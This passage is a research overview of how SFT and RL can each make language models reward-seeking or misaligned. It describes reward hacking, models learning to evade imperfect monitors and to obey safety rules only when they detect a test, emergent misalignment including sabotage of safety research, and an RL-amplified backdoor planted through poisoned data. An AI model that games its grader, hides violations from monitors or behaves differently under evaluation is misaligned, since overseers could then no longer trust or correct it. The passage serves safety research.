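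These comparisons follow one model through one RL run, so the amount of RL is the most likely cause, but they don't include a version of o3 that got an equal amount of SFT. SFT can teach reward-seeking if the demonstrations contain it. To check their method, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on examples of an agent that tried to please its grader. In a test where the grader and users disagreed about coding style, reversing their preferences changed how often the model used a given style by 81 percentage points, in the grader's favor. But the researchers had to put that motive in the demonstrations, whereas o3 developed it as a side effect of training for ability.

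Training that rewards cheating may make a model shift further toward its grader's preferences. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with a program's tests. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On one question of coding style, the retrained gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The retrained Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

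The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. RL did not make Olmo more reward-seeking. Both results may be right, since the models and their RL runs differed.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when RL favors thinking about the reward over habits that happen to earn it. The paper finds that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied.

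A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model practices 1,000 times, and each practice adds 2% to the weight of every strategy that works on that task. If it practices only one task, a habit suited to that task grows as fast as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the practice is spread equally over 100 tasks, each specialized habit is reinforced only 10 times and grows by 22%. The general strategy works on every task, so it is reinforced all 1,000 times and grows about 400-million-fold. It could overtake the habits even if it started a million times rarer.

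Real habits overlap, and nobody knows how rare reward-seeking is before RL, so these numbers are only an illustration. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which parts of an actual training run make a trait more common. The researchers verified it on different RL pipelines and models. If varied training does favor reward-seeking, the variety that helps a model generalize its skills could also help it generalize this motive.

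### When penalties teach concealment

Developers can add a monitor that penalizes cheating or unsafe actions during RL, but an imperfect monitor penalizes only what it detects. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the resulting incentives. In a simple version of the argument, completing a task earns 1 point, and breaking a safety rule costs $c$ points if the monitor notices, which happens with probability $q$. Breaking the rule pays if

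$$p_{\text{break}}-qc>p_{\text{obey}}$$

where the two values of $p$ are the chances of completing the task with and without breaking the rule.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, and the model succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 40% if it obeys. Getting caught breaking the rule loses 3 points. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, breaking the rule earns 0.6 points on average and obeying earns 0.4. If it catches one in five, breaking the rule earns only 0.3, so obeying scores higher. But if the model then learns a way to break the rule that the monitor catches only half as often, breaking the rule scores higher again.

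Baum concludes that RL can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its developers want. More training can then make the model less safe by making it better at avoiding detection. Separate safety training may not fix this, because a model that can tell safety exercises from ordinary tasks could learn to obey the rules only in the exercises. Baum's argument is about incentives, and a particular model may never discover a violation that increases its reward. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model's beliefs about the grader can determine whether it does what it said it would do.

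*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to avoid teaching models to hide their cheating. When a monitor detects cheating, the model still learns from the attempt, but the method confines the changes to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. Deleting these parameters also removed kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. The researchers have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

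Ordinary SFT doesn't reward a model for hiding anything. But if a developer filters demonstrations with the same imperfect monitor, the undetected violations stay in the dataset and the model learns to imitate them.

### From narrow faults to broad misconduct

With either method, a model that learns to misbehave in one narrow task can start to misbehave in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of demonstrations in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the prompts explained that the user needed insecure code for a security class.

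In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar result from RL. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks where cheating could earn a high score. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage AI safety research. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced its other misconduct, though it still cheated.

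The SFT and RL experiments both suggest that a model learns something about what kind of assistant it is, as well as how to write a certain kind of code. Giving an innocent reason for the behavior during training seems to change what the model learns about itself. However, Højmark and colleagues note that models trained with such explanations can still generalize in undesirable ways.

In these experiments, the bad behavior came from different sources under the two methods. The SFT models learned it from demonstrations, where a careful reader could have found it. During RL, the model produced the behavior itself, and a flawed scorer reinforced it. The experiments can't show which method spreads misconduct more easily, because they used different models, tasks and measures.

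### Habits that SFT plants and RL spreads

When RL follows SFT, it can amplify a fault the model learned from the demonstrations. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses simple simulations to study how a model's state before RL affects the outcome. One of its themes is that "the rich get richer", meaning that a behavior that is already common gets more chances to earn a reward and so becomes more common.

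Even a rare behavior can become common if RL rewards it enough. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in which poisoned SFT data taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside service that an attacker controlled. After SFT, the attack worked at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary RL then raised its success rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on new ones. The attacker didn't change the RL data or the reward. The service gave correct answers, so consulting it scored better than the models' own attempts.

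If a model shows the behavior in 0.2% of rollouts, a group of eight rollouts has only a 1.6% chance of including it, but about 160 of 10,000 groups would include it. The attacker could also use the service's replies during RL to give the model biases, such as a preference for a certain brand, that remained when the model no longer consulted the service.

A safety test after SFT could easily miss a behavior this rare, so Zhang recommends monitoring models during and after RL. Finding the poisoned data in advance is also hard. When language models audited the data, fewer than one in 20 of the cases they flagged were real, even after repeated improvements to their instructions.
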